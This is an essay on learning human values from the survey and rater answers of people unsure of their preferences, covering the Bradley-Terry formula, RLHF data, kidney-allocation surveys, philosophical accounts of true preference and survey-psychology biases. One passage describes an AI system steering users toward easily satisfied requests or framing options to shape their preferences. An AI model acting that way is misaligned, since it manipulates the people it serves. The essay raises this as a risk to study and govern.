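# Learning Human Values from Survey Answers When People Are Unsure of Their Preferences

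## How AI systems learn values from answers, and why unsure respondents matter

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Designers have the system infer human values from evidence about people, instead of writing those values in as rules. The evidence can be behaviour, text or, most directly, answers to questions such as which of two outcomes is better or which of two replies the person prefers. Asking is useful because people can often judge a particular case even when they can't state the rule behind their judgment. But people often don't know what they prefer, and many of them answer anyway. An answer may reflect a settled view, a view made up on the spot, or no view at all. Survey researchers, psychologists and economists ran into this problem decades before anyone trained an AI system on such answers.

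### From answers to a model of values

In the basic method, which Irving and Askell describe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), researchers ask people many questions about what they want, fit a statistical model that predicts their answers, and train the AI system to score well according to that model. Training then pushes the system toward whatever the model scores highly, whether or not those scores are correct.

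In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked survey participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Patient A would gain ten years of life from the transplant, has one dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain twenty years, has no dependents and has waited three years. Participants also saw some details about the patients' weight and working hours. They chose A over B by 53% to 47%.

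Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, worked through a simpler version of this question, from collecting people's answers to using them in an algorithm. They recruited 289 people online and showed each of them all 28 pairings of eight fictional patients, who differed in age, in how much they drank before their diagnosis and in whether they had had skin cancer. From the 8,092 answers, the researchers estimated a score for each type of patient. They then added the scores to an algorithm for a kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors with one another. The algorithm used the scores only to break ties between plans that gave the same number of transplants. Even so, in simulations it matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones, while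 the share of patients matched overall stayed at about 62%. The researchers presented this as a proof of concept and advised against using their scores in a real exchange.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same method to chatbots. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt, or score a single reply. A reward model learns to predict their judgments, and further training adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical record in the data as a prompt, the reply the rater preferred and the reply the rater rejected. The record has no field for how sure the rater was.

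When the respondent picks patient A, "A" is their *reported preference*, whatever led them to give that answer. The researcher wants to use it as evidence of the respondent's *true preference*. That phrase is only a placeholder for now, because people dispute whether everyone has a true preference about kidney patients and what sort of thing it would be.

Response error is any gap between a respondent's answer and their actual preference. Some of this error is *noise*, which averages out over many answers. For example, a respondent who sometimes misreads a line will mistakenly favour patient A about as often as patient B. Error that keeps pushing answers in the same direction is *bias*, such as a tendency to pick whichever patient appears on the left of the screen. With bias, collecting more answers only makes the researcher more confident in the wrong result.

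The kidney survey collects *stated preferences*, which researchers infer from what people say. Researchers infer *revealed preferences* from what people do, using evidence such as clicks, likes or a hospital's record of who received kidneys. Actions are not necessarily better evidence than answers, because a click can come from habit, and a hospital can pass over a patient because no compatible organ was available.

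### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to values, most of this work relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a number u, its value to the chooser, and makes the chance of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their numbers:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(u_A - u_B)))

| Value difference, u_A - u_B | exp(-(u_A - u_B)) | Chance of answering "A" |
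|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.368 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 95% |

A respondent who values the two patients equally is as likely to say "B" as "A". If they value patient A more by 1, they say "A" about three times in four, and if the difference is 3, they still say "B" about once in twenty times. Adding the same amount to both values doesn't change these probabilities, so only the difference between the values is meaningful.

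Fitting the model means finding the values that would make the given answers most probable. In a small example from Freedman and colleagues, 100 people compare three patients two at a time. They pick patient a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. The best-fitting values put a ahead of b by about 0.56 and ahead of c by about 0.92. (Freedman and colleagues use scores of 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which are the exponentials of such values.) With these values, the formula predicts 64, 71 and 59 choices. The match is not exact because two differences have to account for three results.

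In that example, the 63 votes for a could come from a group in which 63 people are certain of a and 37 are certain of b. They could also come from a group of 100 people who are all unsure but lean slightly toward a. The formula gives the same values in both cases.

A large difference in value between two options reflects how rarely people chose the lower-valued one, and doesn't show that much is at stake. In the kidney survey, the highest-scoring patient type scored more than four times as high as the second, but Freedman and colleagues warn against concluding that saving the first is four times as important. If two patients were alike except that one had waited a week longer, nearly everybody might choose the one who had waited longer without caring much about the choice.

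How much the formula assumes depends on how one interprets it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and denies that it commits anyone to the view that human values are literally a single number. Under that interpretation, the formula predicts choices, and one can check the predictions against answers held back from the fitting. Treating it as a measurement requires the much stronger assumption that the respondent has a fixed value before being asked and that the answer is a noisy reading of it, like the slightly different figures a bathroom scale gives each morning for the same weight.

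RLHF relies on the stronger reading once training treats the fitted score as what people want. In *Position*, a critique of how the field treats its data, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumes each rater has a preference about the reply and that the rating task captures it. Some failures are visible in the answers. No set of fixed values fits a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that such cycles occur when different attributes decide different comparisons. An unsure respondent is harder to detect because a single answer from them looks ordinary.

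### Three respondents who answer "A"

Suppose three people look at the two kidney patients and all answer "A". Sara is sure. She cares about dependents and waiting time, and she would give the same answer next month. Tom is almost undecided, but he gives the dependent slightly more weight than the ten extra years. Nina has no view. She has never thought about who should get a kidney and sees no reason in the descriptions to choose either patient, but the survey won't let her continue until she picks one.

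For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the US public about such choices, and some responded much like Sara and Tom. One participant, looking at a different pair, decided quickly because every feature they cared about favoured patient A. Another, looking at the pair above, chose A because ten more years might let a parent see a child into young adulthood, then added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A third thought the pros and cons cancelled out, so they went by time on the waiting list, which also favours A.

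The clearest parallel for Nina comes from chatbot ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user said "Hello" and the chatbot politely offered help. It is hard to see what value those scores could measure.

Under the formula, a single answer reveals little about how firm a person's preference is. Suppose Sara has a value difference of 3, so she answers "A" 95% of the time, Tom has a difference of 0.1, so he answers "A" 52% of the time, and Nina picks at random. If a researcher draws one of the three at random and hears "A", the chance that the answer came from Sara rises from 33% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.52 + 0.50), or about 48%. It is still slightly more likely that the answer came from Tom or Nina, who have no firm view. Telling those two apart would take thousands of repetitions, because Tom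 chooses "A" 52% of the time and Nina 50%.

Participants in a study by Boerstler and colleagues departed from their usual answer on contested kidney pairs 10 to 18% of the time on average, yet the researchers observe that surveys for AI systems almost always ask each question only once. They imagine a doctor who favours spreading resources equally across hospitals one day and treating as many patients as possible the next, with nothing relevant having changed. A survey that reached the doctor on only one of those days would record a clear preference. The answer format can also hide doubt. *Indecision Modeling* (2020), which uses the same kidney question, points out that earlier studies of such choices looked only at strict preferences, in which one patient must be preferred to the other.

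A system that treats Sara, Tom and Nina alike makes a different mistake about each. It treats Tom's answer as a settled preference and acts on it, although one more fact about either patient might have changed his mind and he might have welcomed being asked again. It infers a reason for Nina's choice when she had none. A model that scores patients by their features has to attribute her click to those features, so it may give extra weight to having dependents and then apply that weight to patients nobody was asked about.

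Suppose 60 of 100 respondents are like Sara and 40 are like Nina. On average, the Saras answer "A" 57 times and the Ninas 20 times. The best-fitting value difference for 77 "A" answers out of 100 is about 1.2, which is far too low for the Saras and doesn't describe any preference the Ninas have. Now suppose the Ninas always click the patient on the left. The number of "A" answers rises to 97 and the estimate to 3.5 when A is on the left, and they fall to 57 and 0.3 when B is. The estimate changes with the screen layout even though nobody's values have changed. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients' sides at random, which turns this sort of bias back into noise. Here, that would bring the estimate back to 1.2, which no longer depends on the layout but still doesn't fit either group.

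Many practitioners would reply that errors of this kind average out in large datasets, and there is some evidence that noise does. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 simulated comparisons in which noise drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula reversed about a third of the labels. The trend seen with clean labels persisted, though the fit was a little looser, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons before the errors average out. But these errors were exactly the kind that the formula describes. Every simulated label started from a real underlying value, so the experiment included respondents like Sara and Tom but none like Nina.

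Real raters' errors seem to lean in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13 points on average. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap may arise because someone who rates nearly everything at the top of the scale has little room to be inconsistent. But if errors lean toward leniency, hiring more raters will not cancel them out. Where one reply is plainly better than the other, Ghafouri and colleagues expect most raters to have a stable preference and the usual methods to work. They worry about judgments of harm, political neutrality or controversial advice, where more people are likely to be in Tom's or Nina's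 position.

### Where such answers are in use

As of 2026, developers still use human preference data to build leading AI models, but they disclose little about how much the data matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, lists "preference selection" among the tasks that crowd workers do to improve the company's models. Google's July summary of Gemini training data (2026) includes human preference data. Google also lets business customers tune Gemini on their own pairs of preferred and rejected replies, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most model providers as relying heavily on RLHF and disclosing little about the process.

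Developers have partly replaced human feedback with judgments by other AI models and with rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), many systems still use some human supervision to maintain quality.

The public has already answered questions of this type for a real policy process on kidney allocation. In early 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which designs the US allocation rules, invited people to compare goals, such as medical urgency, two at a time. According to its minutes (OPTN, 2022), the answers were meant to help its committees discuss how much weight to give each patient attribute, so they did not set the policy directly.

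AI developers can also reuse old judgments instead of collecting new ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training a language model, takes its RLHF rewards from a reward model that another group had already released, and collects no new human labels for that stage. A developer who downloads such a reward model gets only its scores and can't ask the original respondents how unsure they were.

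## Deciding what the answers are evidence of

Suppose a respondent called Maya reads about the two kidney patients on Monday and chooses A, who has a dependent. On Tuesday she reads the same descriptions and chooses B, who would gain twenty years of life instead of ten. She has learned nothing new about either patient. A researcher could average her answers, pick one, ask her again or leave the pair unranked. The sensible option depends on what the researcher takes Maya's true preference to be.

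Researchers often don't specify what the answers are evidence of. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. At least four accounts of true preference are in use, and each implies treating Maya's case differently.

### A settled preference behind noisy answers

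On the simplest account, which RLHF relies on, Maya already ranks the two patients, and each answer reflects her ranking imperfectly.

The best argument for this account comes from situations where somebody has to act on the answers. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a proposal by the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, who imagine a physician choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once took a survey about hypothetical gambles with their health, and some of the answers conflict. The physician has to decide without asking again. The economists blame the conflict on the survey, which they regard as a crude way to measure values that the patient does have. If they are right, the physician should correct the answers for the survey's errors, because the alternative is to use somebody else's values.

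Bleichrodt and his co-authors base their correction on a model of how people actually choose under risk. One part of the model describes how people misweigh probabilities, and another describes how much more they mind losses than they enjoy equal gains. The researchers fit the model to the patient's answers, reset both parts to the values a consistent chooser would have, and use the result to pick the treatment. Suppose the patient answers as if a 1% risk of death were 5%. The corrected model keeps the patient's dislike of dying but puts the risk back at 1%. When the patient is awake, the researchers would rather interview them and ask them to reconsider the answers that conflict.

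A researcher who accepts this account would fit the Bradley-Terry formula to Maya's two answers. The best estimate of the value difference is zero, but two answers are weak evidence. Someone with no preference would answer "A" and then "B" 25% of the time. Someone who favours A by 1, and so picks A about three times in four, would do so 20% of the time. Only a strong preference looks unlikely, since someone with a difference of 3 would answer this way less than 5% of the time. The researcher should therefore ask Maya again, perhaps many times, and expect the noise to average out. If A ends up slightly ahead, the system treats A as what she wants.

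### What the person would say if better informed

A settled preference can still rest on a mistake. The economist John Harsanyi therefore distinguished *manifest* preferences from *true* ones in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

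Harsanyi wanted to protect a principle he called preference autonomy, which makes a person's own wants the final test of what is good or bad for them. But people sometimes want things that are bad for them, and an outsider who overrules them by some other standard abandons the principle. Harsanyi thought it only makes sense to say that someone wants the wrong thing if that want conflicts with their own deeper preferences. His example in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a drug that doesn't work against his type of infection. Ron wants to recover, and he would ask for an effective one if he knew the medical facts. Giving him the effective drug respects his preferences better than following his request.

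Irving and Askell propose a similar target for AI systems in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They imagine helping a person see and avoid their own biases, giving them all the knowledge in the world and letting them think for as long as they like. Alignment could mean matching "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". Philosophers call this end point reflective equilibrium. It is appealing because a question can have a right answer that the respondent can't give today. For example, whether an injury amounts to malpractice may depend on details of medicine and law that few respondents know.

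A respondent can't go through this procedure, so a system would have to estimate its result. Harsanyi accepts that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. One method that Irving and Askell discuss is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their example, about where to go on vacation, one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge learns facts they might not have thought to look for. Irving and Askell guess that debate amplifies the judge's existing inclinations. It would help a judge who is willing to drop a bias once someone points it out, and it could make things worse with a judge who enjoys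 hearing the bias confirmed.

On this account, the researcher should find out what differed between Maya's two days. If she answered in a hurry on Monday and took ten minutes on Tuesday, Tuesday's answer is better evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends models of human choice that give more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. If nothing differed, the system has to predict what Maya would say after much more thought. The prediction might be an answer she gave on neither day, such as drawing lots between the two patients.

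There may not be one such answer to predict. Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans, whose moral judgments come from a messy combination of brain areas in which reasoning has only a limited role. Suppose Maya would settle on A if she first heard the arguments about dependents, and on B if she first heard the arguments about years of life. Unlimited time wouldn't help, because each order would lead to a different stable conclusion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people's preferences sometimes change for reasons unrelated to becoming better informed. A person may take up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or adopt a new way of life. Their later preferences differ from their earlier ones but don't correct them.

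### Sugden's objection to the inner rational agent

Both accounts so far assume that a consistent set of preferences can be recovered from inconsistent answers. The economist Robert Sugden has argued against this assumption for years, and Irving and Askell quote him when they explain their own doubts. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden set out the argument against economists who want to help people choose what they "really" prefer.

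Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. One group chose between a mug and various amounts of money. The other group received the mug first and said whether they would sell it back for the same amounts. Both groups faced the same outcomes, since each student would leave with either a mug or some money. But the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Receiving the mug first is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as much, so the difference looks irrational. The experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. A researcher who averages the two gets $5.12, but the experiment gives no evidence that this is the students' real valuation either.

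Behavioural economists usually respond that people's true preferences are the ones they would show with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this with a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary man, is more likely to take the cream cake in a cafeteria when it is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. It is hard to see why the cake's position would stop affecting him. Joe noticed a cake and wanted it, without miscalculating or forgetting anything. Better reasoning removes errors of reasoning, and Joe's choice may not involve any.

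If that is right, economists who expect consistent preferences to appear once errors are removed must be assuming that people had consistent preferences all along. Infante and colleagues describe this as picturing a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists have not explained how this inner agent thinks or why its preferences would be consistent.

Infante and colleagues acknowledge one limit to their objection. In some energy markets, suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It is reasonable to call that a mistake, because almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, and the prices provide an independent ranking. Ron's pneumonia is similar, since the medical facts show which drug serves his aim. Neither the mug question nor the kidney question has such a ranking.

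The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues criticise, defends the idea of mistaken preferences by treating a preference as a judgment. In his view, people prefer an option when they rank it higher after considering everything they think is relevant. Judgments can go wrong through inattention, overconfidence or inertia, so preferences can too. This explains how Maya could be mistaken on one of the two days, but it doesn't show which one.

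In *The precision fallacy* (2026), Thoma replies that corrected preferences can be the ones a person *ought* to have, given their own desires and commitments, even if those preferences don't already exist inside the person. This seems to answer the charge of bad psychology, since it doesn't assume an inner agent, but Thoma argues that the project often fails anyway. Suppose someone is choosing between two flats at the same rent. One is small and tasteful with a short commute, and the other is large and tacky but close to nature. The person picks the first flat one day and the second the next, and on each day would pay an extra euro to get their choice. If rationality requires a stable ranking, they could meet that requirement by always preferring the first flat, always preferring the second, or treating the two as equally good. If their desires don't settle how much a short commute counts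 against a nearby forest, nothing makes one of these rankings the correct one. Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer, from the fact that people should have precise preferences, that there is already a precise answer to measure.

The same may be true of Maya. If so, more data won't help the researcher, because there is no more exact preference to find until Maya settles the matter. The economists Bernheim and Rangel propose a cautious approach, which both Infante and colleagues and Thoma discuss. The approach keeps only the rankings that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change. If Maya prefers both A and B to a third patient on Monday and again on Tuesday, the system can use that preference. It records no ranking between A and B.

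### A preference formed while answering

If Maya had no ranking to recover, she may have formed her preferences while answering. Many psychologists hold that people often do this, using whatever the question brings to mind. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) applies this idea to AI, drawing on work by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others. People's preferences can change depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People also view a medical treatment more favourably when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the two numbers carry the same information. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking a question itself affects how a preference forms.

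A survey of Americans from around 1950 illustrates this. When interviewers asked first whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed. They then asked whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union, and 66% agreed. When they reversed the order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% supported the communist ones.

If the two groups of respondents were alike and the reversed order turned nobody against the communist journalists, then 36% would have said yes in either order and 27% no. The other 37% would have answered differently depending on the order. Some people presumably had firm views about press freedom or national security. For the rest, the opening question seems to have made them think of one of these concerns. People who have just agreed that Americans should report freely from Moscow may find it awkward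 to deny the other side the same freedom.

On the construction account, it is a mistake to ask for the real opinion of that 37%, because their values are *underdetermined*, meaning that the facts about them don't settle the question either way. Defenders of the other two accounts can respond, but each response has a problem. Someone who believes in settled preferences has to say which order distorts the answer, or average the two and report 54.5% support, a figure that neither order produced. Someone who looks for informed preferences might favour the reversed order because it reminds people of fairness between the two countries, which is a relevant consideration. But a question about spies would also have reminded them of a relevant consideration, and it would probably have pushed their answers the other way.

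On the construction account, both of Maya's answers are genuine and neither is a response error. Perhaps she was thinking of her own children on Monday and of a young friend on dialysis on Tuesday. The researcher should record each answer with its circumstances, and should not expect repeating the question to reveal a hidden ranking. If a decision depends on her view, someone has to choose which circumstances should count, which is partly a value judgment. Maya could make that choice herself, for example by saying she trusts what she thinks after sleeping on a question. Interviewers can also help her form a view before they record it.

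On this account, a system that can affect what people come to prefer can also satisfy them by changing their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how an assistant that earns rewards across many tasks would have an incentive to steer its user toward requests that are easy to fulfil. In Maya's case, a system that finds patient A easier to arrange could mention the dependent first. Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern how a system influences people's preferences over time, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and manipulation is limited.

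This account does not fit every answer. Ron's request for the wrong drug is an error, however he came to make it. Some people also give the same answer no matter how one asks. Kanwal and Tran report that making a choice tends to change later preferences most when the original preferences were weak or uncertain, which suggests that construction matters mainly for people who are unsure.

### Preferences as the wrong target

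Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think all this attention to preferences is misplaced. In economics and AI research, a preference only ranks one option above another. The ranking might mean that a person tends to choose the option, likes it more or judges it better overall, and it leaves out their reasons. Without those reasons, a system has no basis for predicting how the person would want their answer applied to a new case. The researchers propose that people's preferences come from values such as honesty, health or fairness, and that a system should learn those values.

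They model a decision in three steps. A person first *evaluates* the options on each value separately, then *commensurates*, which means weighing the values against each other as far as they can, and finally *decides*. The middle step can fail. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. A single score for each option can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

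Under this model, Maya's views may have changed less overnight than her answers imply. She may have thought on both days that having a dependent and two more years of waiting count for A, and that ten extra years of life count for B, but weighed these considerations differently. A researcher who records only "A, then B" loses what stayed the same, which may be the most reliable information Maya can give.

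Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should aim to meet the standards that suit its role, rather than to satisfy preferences, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. They argue that RLHF already works a little like this. Raters who judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless are usually judging it against a standard, not saying what they would want for themselves, so their answers are evidence of what the standard requires. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a *good assistant*. If Maya had a hard choice to make in her own life, a good assistant would help her understand the options without pretending to know which was best. A system that allocates kidneys would follow publicly agreed rules, and Maya's answers would matter as one contribution to the debate about those rules.

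This seems right about kidneys, where a patient's chances shouldn't depend on what one respondent happened to be thinking that day. But much of the measurement problem remains. Somebody still has to ask people which standards they would agree on, and Maya may be just as unsure how much dependents should count in a fair rule as she is about these two patients. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences to help them. And they accept using a single score in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade off one consideration against another.

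### When correcting an answer removes it

An account of true preference also determines when a researcher may overrule a respondent. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) raise three worries about correcting answers for psychological effects. The correction requires a model in which the effect hides the person's "true" values, and those values may not correspond to anything real. It may also throw away useful information. Finally, people with the power to correct answers could use it to remove feedback they find inconvenient.

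The last worry applies even when a developer discards only a few answers. If 100 people split 53 to 47 for A, as in the kidney survey, a developer who prefers to maximise years of life can switch the majority to B by discarding seven "A" answers, perhaps as emotional reactions to the mention of a dependent. The developer may sincerely believe that those seven people were biased. People notice bias more easily in answers they disagree with, and on a question like this no independent fact would expose the error.

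Some correction is necessary, because the answers contain known distortions, such as a habit of clicking the patient on the left. But the researcher should be able to justify a correction without looking at which patients it favors. Swapping the patients' sides at random meets this standard, since nobody thinks the side of the screen is a reason to give someone a kidney and the researcher decides on the swap before any answers arrive. Discarding answers that mention dependents does not, because many people think having dependents is such a reason.

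Some exclusions are openly moral rather than corrections of error. Harsanyi would leave sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of any calculation of the social good, even when they meet his definition of a person's true preferences. He says what he is excluding and why, so a reader who disagrees about envy, for example, can argue with his reasons. The same exclusion would be much harder to argue with if it were presented as bias correction.

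### What to write down before collecting data

None of the four accounts fits every question. Treating answers as noisy readings is reasonable where people know the options well or where an outside fact such as price ranks them. The better-informed self is a useful target when the respondent lacks a fact that plainly bears on their own goal. For unfamiliar moral choices like Maya's, Thoma's argument and the journalist survey make it risky to assume that a hidden answer exists, and the system's role may matter more than any one person's ranking. A practitioner who chooses among these accounts after seeing the data can pick the one that gives the most welcome result. So they should settle the following points in writing beforehand:

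- **What respondents are judging.** They might be reporting what they would enjoy, what they think is best overall or whether something meets a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. Many might say yes and still think, all things considered, that developers shouldn't build it.
- **What would count as an error.** This means listing the circumstances that should make no difference, such as screen position, and the ones that may properly change an answer, such as a new medical fact. Question order needs a decision of its own, because an earlier question can distract people or remind them of something relevant.
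- **What the system will do with "A" on Monday and "B" on Tuesday.** It could average the answers, favour the more considered one, keep both with their circumstances or leave the pair unranked. If "unranked" is a possible result, the data format needs a place for it.
- **Which answers the researchers may change or drop, and on whose authority.** They should keep the original answers and report the results with and without each correction, so that respondents and critics can see what it did.
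- **What result would show that the chosen account is wrong.** Researchers who assume a settled preference with random noise should expect Maya's share of "A" answers to stay about the same when they reorder the questions. If it moves predictably with the order, the assumption is wrong.

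## How an unsure person comes to give an answer

A researcher needs to know which circumstances affect an answer in order to list in advance the ones that shouldn't. *The Psychology of Survey Response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) divides answering into four stages. The respondent understands the question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgment and reports it in the form the survey allows.

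People don't always go through all four stages. Someone with a settled view, like Sara, can recall and report it. Maya, who chose patient A on Monday and B on Tuesday, has to put an answer together, and something can go wrong at every stage. Tourangeau and Rasinski argued in *Cognitive processes underlying context effects in attitude measurement* (1988) that earlier questions alone can affect all four stages. They can suggest what a later question is about, bring certain beliefs to mind, or make an answer seem redundant because the person has just said something similar.

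### Understanding the question

Words such as "helpful" leave respondents to decide what they are judging. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have lost their job. One reply explains how to claim benefits and another offers sympathy. The raters may pick different replies without disagreeing about what either reply is good for. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently, so repeating the question won't expose the misunderstanding.

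An unsure person can interpret the same question differently from one occasion to the next. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a teacher whom interviewers asked in May and again in June about the right level of US government services and spending. In May, the teacher emphatically wanted more spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview, and seems to have taken the question to be about education in May and about the size of government in June.

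Some people answer without knowing what the words mean. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) discusses a survey of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, in which 14% to 47% of those who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion, depending on the question. Among people who didn't know a basic fact about the issue, 62% to 83% had an opinion. The second result is less worrying, because someone can have a sensible view about who should get a kidney without knowing how surgeons transplant one, but it is harder to say what an opinion means when the person can't define the thing it is about.

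Harder questions also get less consistent answers. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same question twice within one survey, with enough other questions in between that nobody reported noticing the repeat. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender. But 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation, which asked them to picture a seven-point scale and place themselves on it. Some of that gap arises because seven options leave more room to differ than two or three.

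### Recalling what bears on it

Once Maya has decided what the question is about, she has to think of reasons. Zaller and Feldman call a reason for taking one side a *consideration*. They argue that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues but think of only a few at a time. In a 1987 study, interviewers asked Americans about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and also asked what came to mind. Of the people who described their thoughts just after answering, 36% to 48% showed some conflict, depending on the issue. About 75% of those who talked about each side before answering showed some conflict.

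The considerations that come to mind depend partly on chance. If Maya happens to think of different people on Monday and Tuesday, any resulting difference in her answers is noise to the researcher, because other respondents will have had other things on their minds. But the questionnaire can also supply the reminder, and then the same mental process produces bias. If a question about childcare comes just before the kidney question, it reminds every respondent of dependents, and the results lean toward patient A no matter how many people answer.

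Order effects like the one in the survey about communist journalists mainly affect people who are torn. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments by Tourangeau and others on people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important. Changing the preceding questions shifted these people's answers by 19 percentage points on average, ranging from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending. It didn't affect the other respondents.

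### Forming a judgment

Two people with the same considerations in mind can reach different conclusions, depending on how the survey describes the options and on its answer format. People react differently to a treatment's survival rate than to the same treatment's death rate, which is an example of a *framing effect*. A respondent who already knows how much risk they would accept can convert one figure into the other, but one who doesn't is more likely to go by how good or bad the option sounds.

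A number in the question can have a similar effect. *Anchoring* is the pull of a starting figure on a later estimate, and Burone and Leitner (2025) measured it in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*. They asked roughly 1,200 people in Spain to imagine a year without any health problems in exchange for a lower budget. The first offer was set at random. Someone who spent €1,200 a month, for example, might choose between their present life and perfect health with €1,050 a month. The second offer was higher or lower depending on that choice. Then everyone named the smallest budget they would accept with perfect health.

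| Cut in spending in the first offer | Average cut people said they would accept |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 25.8% |
| 25% | 31.9% |
| 50% | 41.9% |

For someone who spends €1,200 a month, that is the difference between giving up about €310 and about €500. Respondents followed the starting figure even though they were valuing their own health, which they might be expected to know better than the value of cleaner air. The high starting offer had less effect on university graduates and on people who said they could clearly imagine the trade, which suggests that the anchor has more effect on people who find the question hard.

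As with the coffee mugs, averaging the groups wouldn't reveal a true value. The average here is about 33%, but a fourth group that started at 75% would probably have raised it. Burone and Leitner question whether a true willingness to pay exists.

Nearly a third of their respondents also named a budget that contradicted the choices they had just made. For example, someone might refuse to give up 25% of their spending and then name 40% as their limit. When the researchers asked people why they had corrected such answers, most said they had made a mistake, but 101 said they had changed their minds.

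Asking for a different type of answer can reverse a person's ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic documented such *preference reversals* in 1971, using gambles. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another offers a 10% chance of $90. Each is worth $9 on average. Many people would rather play the first bet but put a higher price on the second. The usual explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. People may give both answers carefully and consistently. No single pair of values fits both answers, so a system that learns from choices would rank the bets in the opposite order from one that learns from prices. The same could happen with chatbot replies if a developer collected comparisons from some raters and scores from others.

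### Reporting the answer

Finally, Maya has to fit her judgment to the options on the screen. If she leans slightly toward A and the survey offers only A and B, she gives the same answer as Sara. Even people who would rather not answer often answer anyway unless the survey gives them a way to decline. Smith describes an experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a large US survey, in which people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who answered "don't know" was 4.7% when interviewers didn't mention that option and 22.4% when they did. So roughly 18% of people would place themselves on the scale only if the survey didn't offer "don't know". Some of them may have had a faint view but chosen "don't know" because it took less effort.

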